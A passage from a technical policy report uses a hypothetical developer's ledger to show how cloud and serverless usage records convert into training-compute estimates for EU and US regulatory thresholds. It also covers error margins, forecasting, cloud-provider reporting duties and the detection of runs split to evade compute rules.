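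Knowing the region would still not show whether a job of the reported size could have run there. Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed 187 cloud regions in October 2023 and interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud providers. None would or could say how many GPUs any region had, which providers keep highly confidential. Only nine of the regions offered H100s at the time, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands, so the chip type on a bill helped show where a job ran. H100s are probably available in many more places now, which makes chip type a much weaker clue.

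## Converting usage records into operations

Fernhill's ledger gives the size of each job in tokens, and other developers' ledgers will also contain accelerator-hours and credits. To compare the total with a compute threshold, the developer must convert every row into operations. The European Commission's guidelines describe two methods. The hardware method uses the chips and how long they ran, and the architecture method uses the size of the model and the amount of data. A provider may use either method for any stage, or another method if it is accurate enough.

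The details of the method matter a good deal for Fernhill, because its pre-training compute alone is only 10 per cent below the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler thought the details were not critical, because the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a regulator watching the whole industry.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware formula in the guidelines is the one given earlier, with N for the number of chips, L for seconds, H for the peak rate and U for average utilisation:

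C = N × L × H × U

If the number of chips changes, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

A bill in accelerator-seconds already gives N × L. If a job on H100s is billed for 57,600 GPU-seconds and the utilisation was 40 per cent, the calculation is

57,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

For a mixture of chips, the guidelines allow an average peak rate, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This gives the right total only if all the chips ran for the same time. If 100 A100s ran for ten hours and 100 H100s ran for one, the average peak rate is about 650 trillion FLOP/s. Applying it to all 1,100 chip-hours overstates the total by 74 per cent, assuming equal utilisation, because most of the hours were on the slower chips. Serverless bills usually price each type of chip separately, so it is easier and safer to convert each line with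 its own peak rate.

Utilisation is the difficult term to estimate. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for training language models, but this comes from a 2022 source, and chips and software have changed since. The Commission's examples assume 50 per cent without explaining why. A developer near a threshold should use a measurement from its own job, because a threefold range is far too wide to show whether it has crossed the threshold.

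The utilisation figure in the formula must measure the operations the chip performed as a share of its peak. Many monitoring dashboards instead report "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which the chip was doing anything, which can be 95 per cent while the chip performs 40 per cent of its peak operations. Using 95 per cent in the formula would raise the estimate for Fernhill's pre-training from 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP to 2.1 × 10^25.

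The utilisation figure must also cover the same period as the bill. If a job trained at 45 per cent utilisation for eight hours but was billed for ten, because the chips spent two hours loading data and restarting, the average utilisation over the billed time is 36 per cent.

### Counting from the model and the data

The architecture method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For large dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the guidelines give the rule of thumb used earlier:

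C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The factor of 6 comes from three calculations. The forward pass multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass does two more calculations, each of about the same size. The first finds how the error depends on the inputs to each layer, so that the error can be carried back to the previous layer. The second finds how the error depends on each parameter, which gives the direction in which to adjust that parameter.

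| Calculation | Full training | Training an add-on with the main weights frozen | Generating or reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Carrying the error back through the layers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Finding the adjustment to each main weight | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Operations per parameter per token | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The middle column applies to services such as Tinker. The computer can skip the third calculation for the frozen weights, but it must still carry the error through them to reach the add-on. The add-on's parameters take the full six operations. Erben and colleagues write this as (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D, where "active" seems to mean the parameters being trained. For an add-on with 1 billion parameters and a frozen model with 100 billion, this gives 406 billion operations per token, so 4 × P is close enough. The figure can be lower if the add-on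 is attached only to the last few layers, because the error then doesn't have to go back further than those layers.

For a mixture-of-experts model, P should be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. A developer who trained an add-on to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on Tinker would report 35 times the correct compute if they used the full 397 billion parameters instead of the active 17 billion and a factor of 6 instead of 4.

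D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. One model in the Commission's annex went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D was about 10 trillion. Counting only the tokens in the stored files would have given less than 1 per cent of that.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that compares each token with earlier tokens in the text. Its cost per token grows with the length of the text. As a share of the operations that 6 × P × D counts, it is roughly

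text length in tokens ÷ (12 × width of the model)

where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token inside its layers. A dense model with 100 billion parameters might have a width of 10,000. Attention then adds about 7 per cent for texts of 8,000 tokens, but more than 100 per cent for texts of 131,000.

In practice, most training uses fairly short texts. Erben and colleagues compare the two calculations for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. About 5 per cent of its training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and most of the rest used texts of about 8,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from the detailed one.

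A footnote in the Commission's guidelines appears to misstate when the formula is suitable. It requires the number of parameters to be much larger than a twelfth of the text length, but any model with a billion parameters would pass that test easily, even with texts of a million tokens. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the guidelines cite for the formula, compares the text length with the model's width instead. That test is much stricter, and developers who train on very long texts should use it.

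### Which method suits which bill

| Billing unit | Calculation | Information needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-seconds or accelerator-hours | Seconds × H × U | Utilisation, and the number format for the right peak rate |
| Memory-seconds | Divide by the memory held to get the duration, then multiply by chips × H × U | Memory held, number and type of chips, utilisation |
| Platform credits | Convert to hours or tokens at the operator's rate, then use that row of the table | The rate on the day of the job |
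| Training tokens | Tokens × 6 × P, or × 4 × P if the main weights are frozen | Active parameters |
| Generated tokens, uncached prompt tokens and forward-only passes | Tokens × 2 × P | Active parameters |
| Cached prompt tokens | About zero | The record in which the operator first processed them |
| Hourly training fee or fixed fee per job | Use the tokens and model size if known | Often only the operator has these |

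Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal the model's design. But it is hard to use with a definition that excludes some kinds of work, as the Commission's does. If a job both generates rollouts and tests the model, its chip-hours don't show how many operations went into each. When several customers share a chip, the utilisation reading can't be divided among them. The architecture method suits both cases better if the developer knows the number of tokens.

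The Tinker bill in the earlier example, for a model with 17 billion active parameters, shows how the second method works:

Prompts: 2 × 17 billion × 50 million = 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP

Generation: 2 × 17 billion × 800 million = 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP

Training: 4 × 17 billion × 1 billion = 6.8 × 10^19 FLOP

The total is 9.7 × 10^19 FLOP. Generation accounted for almost half of the spending but only 28 per cent of the operations. The 150 million cached prompt tokens add almost nothing to the total.

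OpenAI's hourly fee for reinforcement fine-tuning is the hardest charge to convert. The customer doesn't know how many chips the job used, and can't use the architecture method instead because OpenAI has not published the size of o4-mini. The customer can still estimate a range. Even the higher of the two earlier figures for a 24-hour job, 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, is less than a tenth of the lowest EU limit for modifying another company's model. For one such job, that may be all the customer needs to know. A customer who ran twenty would have to ask OpenAI, because the total could exceed that limit.

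### Fernhill's total

Fernhill's model is dense, and the per-token service that generated its synthetic text also used a dense model, with 100 billion parameters. Usage for the jobs that count toward the EU threshold converts to operations as follows.

| Stage | Tokens | Operations per parameter per token | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 2 trillion | 2 | 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Pre-training | 15 trillion | 6 | 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
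| Rollouts | 3 trillion | 2 | 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Updates | 1 trillion | 6 | 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total | | | 10.6 × 10^24, or 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP |

The pre-training corresponds to 6.32 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. Pre-training alone would leave Fernhill 10^24 FLOP short of 10^25. The other three stages together bring the model's total above 10^25, but no single one would be enough, since the largest added 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

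The excluded evaluation processed 10 billion tokens, which took 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Including it by mistake would have left the total unchanged to three significant figures, so Fernhill needn't spend long deciding whether the test was purely diagnostic.

Larger omissions from the table include attention and the prompts for the synthetic text. Counting attention would raise the total to about 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP if every stage used texts of 8,000 tokens and the model had a width of 10,000. Counting the prompts would add 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP if they contained half as many tokens as the answers and the service cached none of them.

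Reinforcement learning can involve further forward passes. Some training programs run each token through a frozen copy of the model to check how far the new version has moved from it. For Fernhill's trillion tokens, this would add 0.2 × 10^24 operations. The Commission's annex doesn't mention these passes, but its general rule seems to include them. The definition Erben and colleagues propose would count them because the result of each pass depends on the model being trained.

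Their definition, unlike the Commission's, would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic text if a developer could reuse the text to train other models. Fernhill's total would then be 1.02 × 10^25, only 2 per cent over the threshold.

### Assuming the wrong utilisation for generated text

The most likely serious mistake is to use a training figure for the utilisation of chips that were generating text. Fernhill generated its rollouts on serverless accelerators, so its bill is in H100-hours. If the chips ran at 10 per cent utilisation, the job took about 1.69 million H100-hours. Someone who saw that number on the bill and assumed 40 per cent would calculate

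1.69 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is four times the correct figure for the rollouts, and it raises Fernhill's total from 1.06 × 10^25 to 1.24 × 10^25.

Utilisation is often low when a model generates text, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip has to read the weights from memory for each one. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and perform at most 989 trillion operations a second, so it has to perform about 295 operations for every byte it reads to reach full utilisation. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations for each text the chip is generating, which comes to one operation per byte per text. Utilisation therefore can't exceed about 10 per cent with 30 texts in progress at once, or about 41 per cent with 120.

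This calculation leaves out other data the chip must read, so the real figure will usually be lower than the ceiling. Long texts lower it further, because each one needs its own working memory and fewer fit on the chip. During training and when reading a prompt, the chip can process many tokens of the same text together each time it reads the weights, so memory limits it much less.

The mistake doesn't change whether Fernhill's model crosses the threshold, but it could for a slightly smaller model. Had Fernhill pre-trained on 12 trillion tokens, its correct total would have been 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the mistaken one 1.06 × 10^25. The company would have taken on the duties for a model with systemic risk because it used the wrong percentage.

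The remedy is to use the token count wherever there is one. Fernhill's program had to save the rollouts to train on them, so it should be possible to count the 3 trillion tokens even though the platform charged by the second. The count must also include the rollouts that the program discards. If the program saved only the trillion tokens it selected, Fernhill would make the opposite mistake, and its estimate would be a third of the correct figure.

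### Number formats and recomputation

Computers can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. An 8-bit multiplication therefore counts as much as a 16-bit one, although chips typically perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast.

The architecture method needs no adjustment for number format, because the number of operations depends only on the model and the tokens. In the hardware method, the peak rate must match the format. An H100 has a peak of about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so an hour at 40 per cent of that rate produces 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP, compared with 1.4 × 10^18 at 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak. Utilisation must be measured against the same peak, because combining the 8-bit rate with a percentage of the 16-bit rate doubles the result.

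Many jobs use more than one format. If a developer can't separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate for the smallest format, which may overstate the compute but won't understate it. Nvidia's data sheet gives 1,979 trillion for 16-bit numbers too, but that figure assumes structured sparsity, in which half of the weights in each small group are zero. The correct figure for ordinary training is 989 trillion.

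Text generation sometimes uses integer operations instead of floating-point ones. The three state laws expressly count integer operations. The EU threshold refers to floating-point operations, and the guidelines don't address models that ran partly on integers. If integer operations were left out, the same rollouts would count or not depending on how the operator stored the weights, so including them is the safer reading.

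Recomputation affects the two methods differently. If a training program recalculates all the intermediate results of the forward pass, the chip performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The Commission lets providers leave out the extra two, and the architecture formula never includes them.

A utilisation figure from the chip's counters includes recomputed operations. If the counters show 53 per cent and the program recomputes everything, only three-quarters of that, or 40 per cent, counts as training compute under the guidelines. Without the correction, Fernhill's pre-training would appear to have used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

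### What the 30 per cent margin allows

The Commission measures its 30 per cent margin against the reported figure. If a provider reports 10 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value may lie between 7 × 10^24 and 13 × 10^24. It follows that an estimate below the threshold can be good enough to report and still hide a true value above it:

10^25 ÷ 1.3 = 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP

| Estimate | Range of true values with a 30 per cent margin | Position against the EU threshold |
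|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | Below throughout |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 | Estimate below, true value may be above |
| 1.06 × 10^25 | 7.4 × 10^24 to 1.38 × 10^25 | Estimate above, true value may be below |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25 | Above throughout |

Given this estimate, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^24 to about 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, a provider should act on the estimate itself, so Fernhill can't subtract 30 per cent from 1.06 × 10^25 and conclude it has nothing to report.

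The consequences are less clear for a provider that estimated 9.0 × 10^24 in good faith when the true value was 1.1 × 10^25. The estimate was within the margin, but the Act's presumption depends on the computation actually used. The guidelines allow the margin because computation is difficult to estimate, and they do not say that it excuses a missed notification. A provider in this range would be sensible to improve its estimate before relying on it.

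The margin has a larger effect on a company that modifies another company's model, because it then has to estimate both halves of a ratio. Say the modification appears to have used 20 per cent of the original compute. If the first estimate is 30 per cent too low and the second 30 per cent too high, measured against the estimates themselves, the true share is

20 per cent × 1.3 ÷ 0.7 = 37 per cent

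which is over the one-third limit. Any estimated share above about 18 per cent could hide a true one above a third. Errors at both extremes would be unlucky, but the original's compute is often a guess from published information, and may be off by more than 30 per cent.

The three state definitions don't include a margin of error. A developer near 10^26 operations can use the same arithmetic to decide how careful it needs to be, but it can't cite the EU allowance in its defence.

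### Adding up the uncertainties

A provider has to judge whether its total is accurate to within 30 per cent, and that total contains several errors of different sizes. Fernhill might estimate them as follows.

| Stage | Estimate | Possible error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 0.4 × 10^24 | 50 per cent, or 0.20 × 10^24 | Size of the operator's model |
| Pre-training | 9.0 × 10^24 | 5 per cent, or 0.45 × 10^24 | Attention |
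| Rollouts | 0.6 × 10^24 | 20 per cent, or 0.12 × 10^24 | Prompts and discarded text |
| Updates | 0.6 × 10^24 | 10 per cent, or 0.06 × 10^24 | Extra forward passes |

If all four errors were in the same direction, they would add up to 0.83 × 10^24, or 8 per cent of the total, and the lowest possible figure would be 9.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel out, and the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a combined error of 0.51 × 10^24, or 5 per cent, which puts the low end at 10.1 × 10^24, just over the threshold.

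Either way, the estimate's error is well within 30 per cent. The synthetic text has the largest percentage error but contributes less than half as much uncertainty as pre-training. Fernhill would therefore reduce the uncertainty more by calculating attention properly than by pressing the operator for its model's size.

The square-root method is wrong for errors with a common cause. If Fernhill had miscounted its own model's parameters by 10 per cent, pre-training, rollouts and updates would all be wrong by 10 per cent in the same direction. The same applies if every row uses the same assumed utilisation figure. Fernhill should add errors like these directly. The guidelines don't specify how to combine errors, or how confident the provider must be that the true value lies within the margin.

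### Checking one method against the other

A developer that has both chip-hours and tokens for a job can calculate the compute from each and compare the results. Suppose Fernhill's cluster records show 7.2 million H100-hours for pre-training. At 40 per cent utilisation that is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 9.0 × 10^24 from the tokens. The two results agree if average utilisation was 35 per cent, which is plausible if the billed time included restarts. Fernhill can check its logs for restarts.

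Larger gaps deserve more suspicion, and the Commission's own annex contains one. Its Model H has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours, which the annex converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50 per cent utilisation. By the architecture formula, a model of that size would have needed 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. Even with 36 trillion tokens, utilisation would have been only about 16 per cent. Perhaps the chips were much less busy than the annex assumes, or some of the hours went on other work, such as running a larger model for this one to imitate, but the hours alone can't show which.

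The check works only if the two estimates are independent, and often they are not. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6 × P and dividing by the chips' combined peak rate. Putting that figure into the hardware formula gives 6 × P × D again, so the two methods agree even if the developer has the wrong number of parameters. A useful comparison needs utilisation from the chip's counters, corrected for recomputation, or from a similar job measured separately.

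Independent estimates of training compute often differ too much to show which side of a nearby threshold a developer is on. Erben and colleagues report that 23 pairs of estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4, and cite earlier work in which the methods differed by up to a factor of two. They suggest that a regulator could treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. This test would catch a grossly false report, but a developer that had used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 would pass.

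They also recommend using the harmonic mean of the two results as the final figure, which gives a lower number than the ordinary average. With estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, just above it. The choice of average shouldn't decide whether a company has legal duties. The Commission's guidelines don't adopt the harmonic mean. A developer whose two results differ this much should find out which one is wrong.

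### Forecasting a crossing

The provider's first estimate is due before pre-training begins, when there are no bills for most of the work. The architecture method is easier to use at this stage because the developer has already chosen the model size and the amount of data, whereas the hardware method also requires a forecast of utilisation. Chip failures need not change that forecast much. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilisation by about 1 per cent.

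Before pre-training, Fernhill had used 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP on synthetic text and planned to use 9.0 × 10^24 on the main run, so its forecast was 9.4 × 10^24. That left 0.6 × 10^24 below the 10^25 notification threshold for everything afterwards. If Fernhill had also planned the reinforcement learning by then, its forecast would have been 10.6 × 10^24 and it would have had to notify the Commission before pre-training.

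Fernhill generates three rollout tokens for each token it trains on. Every trillion update tokens therefore take 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the updates and the same amount for the rollouts, and the model reaches the threshold after half a trillion update tokens. Fernhill can calculate this when it approves the reinforcement learning, without waiting for the bills.

It could also set a limit on the serverless account, which would work better in generated tokens than in chip-hours. Half of the remaining allowance, 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is available for rollouts. A limit of 84,000 H100-hours would keep the job within that amount even if the chips ran at their full 16-bit rate. But at 10 per cent utilisation the job needs about 840,000 hours, so the limit would stop it after a tenth of the permitted work. A limit of 1.5 trillion generated tokens would stop the job when it had used about 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

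Erben and colleagues suggest recording the shortest and longest planned training times, the expected utilisation and the assumed failure rate. For a project without a fixed end, they propose that the provider notify when it commits to a training programme it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. Serverless projects often have no fixed end and grow one job at a time, so a developer could update its forecast whenever a team asks for a larger budget.

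### Documenting the estimate

The Commission expects providers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. Erben and colleagues add to this list the chips allocated to each stage, the measured utilisation, the training time, and the model's total and active parameter counts. They also suggest a formula for each stage, linked to the records behind it, so that a regulator can repeat the calculation.

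For work on serverless services, each row of the ledger should also state:

- the original quantity and unit, with the operator's export attached
- the rate used to convert credits, and the date of the price list
- the factor of 6, 4 or 2, and whether any weights were frozen
- the peak rate and number format, if the estimate used chip-hours
- where the utilisation figure came from, and whether it includes loading time and recomputation
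- how the calculation treated prompts, discarded text and repeated steps

An entry for Fernhill's rollouts could record that the company counted 3 trillion generated tokens in its own program's log, multiplied that count by 2 × 100 billion, and checked the result against 1.69 million billed H100-hours, which implied 10 per cent utilisation. Someone else could then test each number without access to the model.

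The developer should compare the unrounded total with the threshold and round it only for the notification. Totals of 9.96 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP would both round to 1.0 × 10^25, but only the second is above the threshold. Fernhill would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The record should also name the version of the guidelines. In late August 2026, the Swedish edition of the European Commission's download page, *Riktlinjer om omfattningen av skyldigheterna för leverantörer av AI-modeller för allmänna ändamål* (2025), still showed no revision. A bulletin by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake.

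The threshold could also change, since the Act allows the Commission to adjust it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026, but the Commission had not committed to one. A new threshold would only require comparing the existing total with it, but a change in what counts toward the total would require recalculating it from the individual rows.

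## What cloud providers must report and what their records can show

Fernhill calculated its total from its own ledger. A regulator that doubted the figure would want a second source, most obviously the cloud providers that supplied the chips. But as of December 2026, no EU, US federal or state law described here appears to require cloud providers to report their customers' training runs. The EU AI Act and the three state laws place their duties on developers. The federal rules that reach cloud services are export controls, which depend on who gets the computing power and for what purpose, not on how much was used to train a particular model.

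### The law as of December 2026

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing. According to Fist's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, the rule would have required these companies to identify their customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large model with potentially dangerous capabilities. Each report would have been due within 15 days and would have included the amount of compute and the expected start and end dates.

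The proposal contained no compute threshold. Its only technical figure was a model size of "at least tens of billions of parameters", which a provider can't determine from a bill. The proposal doesn't appear to have been finalized. Rescinding Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for the training reports, although the proposal also relied on an order from President Trump's first term about foreign hackers' use of cloud services.

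California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers too. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one.

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a policy statement on AI training. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says the statement warns US persons that they may need a licence to provide training services. This applies if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an entity headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The test is whether they know the purpose, so even a small job could need a licence.

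BIS went much further on 19 November 2026, when its interim final rule on remote access took effect. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre supplying "significant" compute to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

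"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across several that share work. TPP is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 has a TPP of about 989 × 16 = 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The limit applies to capacity, regardless of how long the chips run. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and would pass it about three weeks later.

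The rule also counts access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a Chinese company bought capacity through a serverless platform, that capacity would count toward the data centre's limit, so the data centre needs to know who its customers' customers are. BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the licence requirement also covers remote access used to train models for the restricted companies. Commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content, are exempt, but companies must report their use of the exemption to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

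These duties will probably give many foreign data centres better customer records, but they do not produce a figure for anyone's training compute.

The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. BIS previously advised that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS now maintains that supplying computing capacity to Chinese companies has been unlawful since 2023 (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

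The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS express authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but she did not name the Remote Access Security Act among them. The Act will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. Even if it passes, BIS would need to write a further rule before any provider had to report training runs.

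### The data that providers hold

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for cloud providers, who could protect advanced models from theft, keep records of compute use, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules.

Record keeping mostly means storing data that providers already collect. Verification takes more work, because the provider has to compare a customer's statement with what the machines did. For example, a customer might say it used 90 million H100-hours, about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, to train three models rather than one. The provider would check whether the pattern of use fits that claim.

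Heim and colleagues rank the available data by how closely it describes the customer's work.

| Data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably by making the job slower |
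| Single machine | Chip utilisation, memory traffic | Some do | Partly, probably by making the job slower |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | New tools would have to verify it without exposing it |

Billing data is the most useful for checking a total, because it is widely available and hard to falsify. It can give an upper bound even if the provider does not know what the jobs were. Suppose an account used one million H100-hours in total. The chips could have performed at most 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP at their full 8-bit rate, so no model trained from scratch in that account alone can have used more than 10^25 FLOP. The bound does not apply if the developer did some of the work elsewhere or started from another company's weights.

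Classifying the jobs is harder. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator.

The proposal covers services that give customers flexible access to hardware, including some platforms, but not services that only offer ready-made models. It would cover Modal's GPU jobs but not a chatbot's API. Tinker is hard to classify because its customers control the training but never choose a machine.

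### Identifying the largest customers

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, recommended a simpler scheme to BIS. Providers would keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of a 10^26-operation threshold. When a customer reached the threshold, the provider would have to verify the customer's identity or end its access.

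At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, so warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of that total would come at 35 million and 56 million. Counting H100-hours suits serverless services because customers don't have to declare anything in advance. The count would also include customers who only run models, but they would face an identity check, which a large customer can easily pass.

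The scheme is weaker when a customer uses several providers. If a developer bought 31 million H100-hours from each of three companies, it would have enough for 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and none of the three would have issued a warning. Heim and Egan therefore want providers to share information about customers approaching the threshold. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. In this example each provider's count is only 44 per cent of the threshold, so sharing would have to start well before the first warning.

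Matching customers also requires knowing who owns them. A Fernhill subsidiary bought the synthetic text, and comparing account names would not connect the subsidiary to Fernhill. Heim and Egan recommend collecting the names of the people who ultimately own each customer. This would help with ordinary corporate groups, but Fist notes that anyone rich enough to pay for a frontier training run can also afford shell companies and false identification.

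The main objection is privacy. Customers expect a cloud provider not to look at their work, and some providers have designed their services so that they technically can't. Fist adds that the provider often competes directly with the AI company whose training it would report. Heim and Egan reply that their scheme needs only chip-hours, chip types and the layout of the cluster, which the provider already knows from the order and the bill.

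A customer's total chip-hours disclose fairly little, although even a total could help a competitor guess the size of an unreleased model. Chip-hours are less useful for attribution, which means assigning compute to a particular model, because they can't show which model a job trained. The data that could show this is much more revealing.

The other objection is cost. Financial companies in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion in 2022 on compliance with rules against financial crime. Heim and Egan reply that banks must check every customer, whereas very few companies come near 10^26 operations. Their reply depends on the threshold being that high. Training with 10^23 FLOP costs less than half a million dollars at serverless list prices, so a threshold set there would affect far more customers, many of them small.

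### Auditing the compute supplied

Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit of the compute that a cloud provider supplies to each customer. They designed it to check possible future limits on sales by foreign cloud providers, but it would produce the kind of figure that a regulator needs for a compute threshold. It has four steps:

1. The provider collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer, with utilisation or power readings where it has them.
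2. It converts each customer's use into FLOP with the hardware formula. If it has no utilisation reading, it assumes a standard figure or estimates the operations from power use.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the result against the accelerator-hours it billed.
4. It sends the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and say these ratings are judgements, not test results. To limit the burden, they suggest auditing only large customers in high-risk jurisdictions. They also think providers would need a way to share information, because a customer can split its work among them.

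An auditor could use the reserved cluster's records to confirm that Fernhill's pre-training figure was about right. But if the auditor assumed a standard utilisation of 40 per cent instead of the actual 35, pre-training alone would appear to cross the EU threshold.

The cloud provider behind the serverless platform would list Fernhill's rollouts under the platform operator's name. If the per-token service rented its machines, the synthetic text would be listed under that company's name. Together these jobs took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Without them, Fernhill's total is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the audit would miss the work that took the model over the threshold.

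Half-yearly reports can also come too late. A 90-day training run can begin and end between two reports, while the EU expects a notification within two weeks. The audit could reveal a missing notification afterwards, but regulators would seldom learn of the run from it in time.

### Detecting a run that someone has split up

Compute structuring means splitting or altering training work so that it escapes a compute-based rule. The name comes from finance, where people break up a large payment to avoid a report to the authorities. A developer might divide a run into consecutive jobs, spread it over several accounts at once, or disguise it as other work. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method for finding all three, based on five assumptions:

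- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training jobs.
- Providers can record the important measurements of each job, such as its hardware, duration and network traffic, without seeing the customer's code or data.
- Providers can verify who their customers are.
- Providers can share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
- Developers want to finish training a frontier model within a reasonable time, at most about 18 months.

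The provider first classifies each job. If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise, the provider checks the total operations the hardware could have performed, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines against set limits. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations per job for a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, so that the pieces of a divided run are still noticed.

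They deliberately accept false alarms to miss fewer real training runs. They also argue that disguising a job can only add activity, so the job still uses the operations and bandwidth that training needs and stays above the limits.

The provider then looks at each customer's suspect jobs over every possible period. It adds up the compute used by jobs that ran one after another, and flags the customer for inspection if the total exceeds the legal threshold or the average rate exceeds a set limit. For jobs that ran at the same time, it adds only those that exchanged more than a certain amount of data, since the parts of one training run must share their updates. It then combines the consecutive and simultaneous jobs and repeats the test.

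Seferis and Fist would set the rate limit so low that anyone staying below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. They consider that safe, because the field would have moved on by then. For 10^26 FLOP over three years, the average rate is

10^26 ÷ (3 × 365 × 86,400 seconds) = 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s

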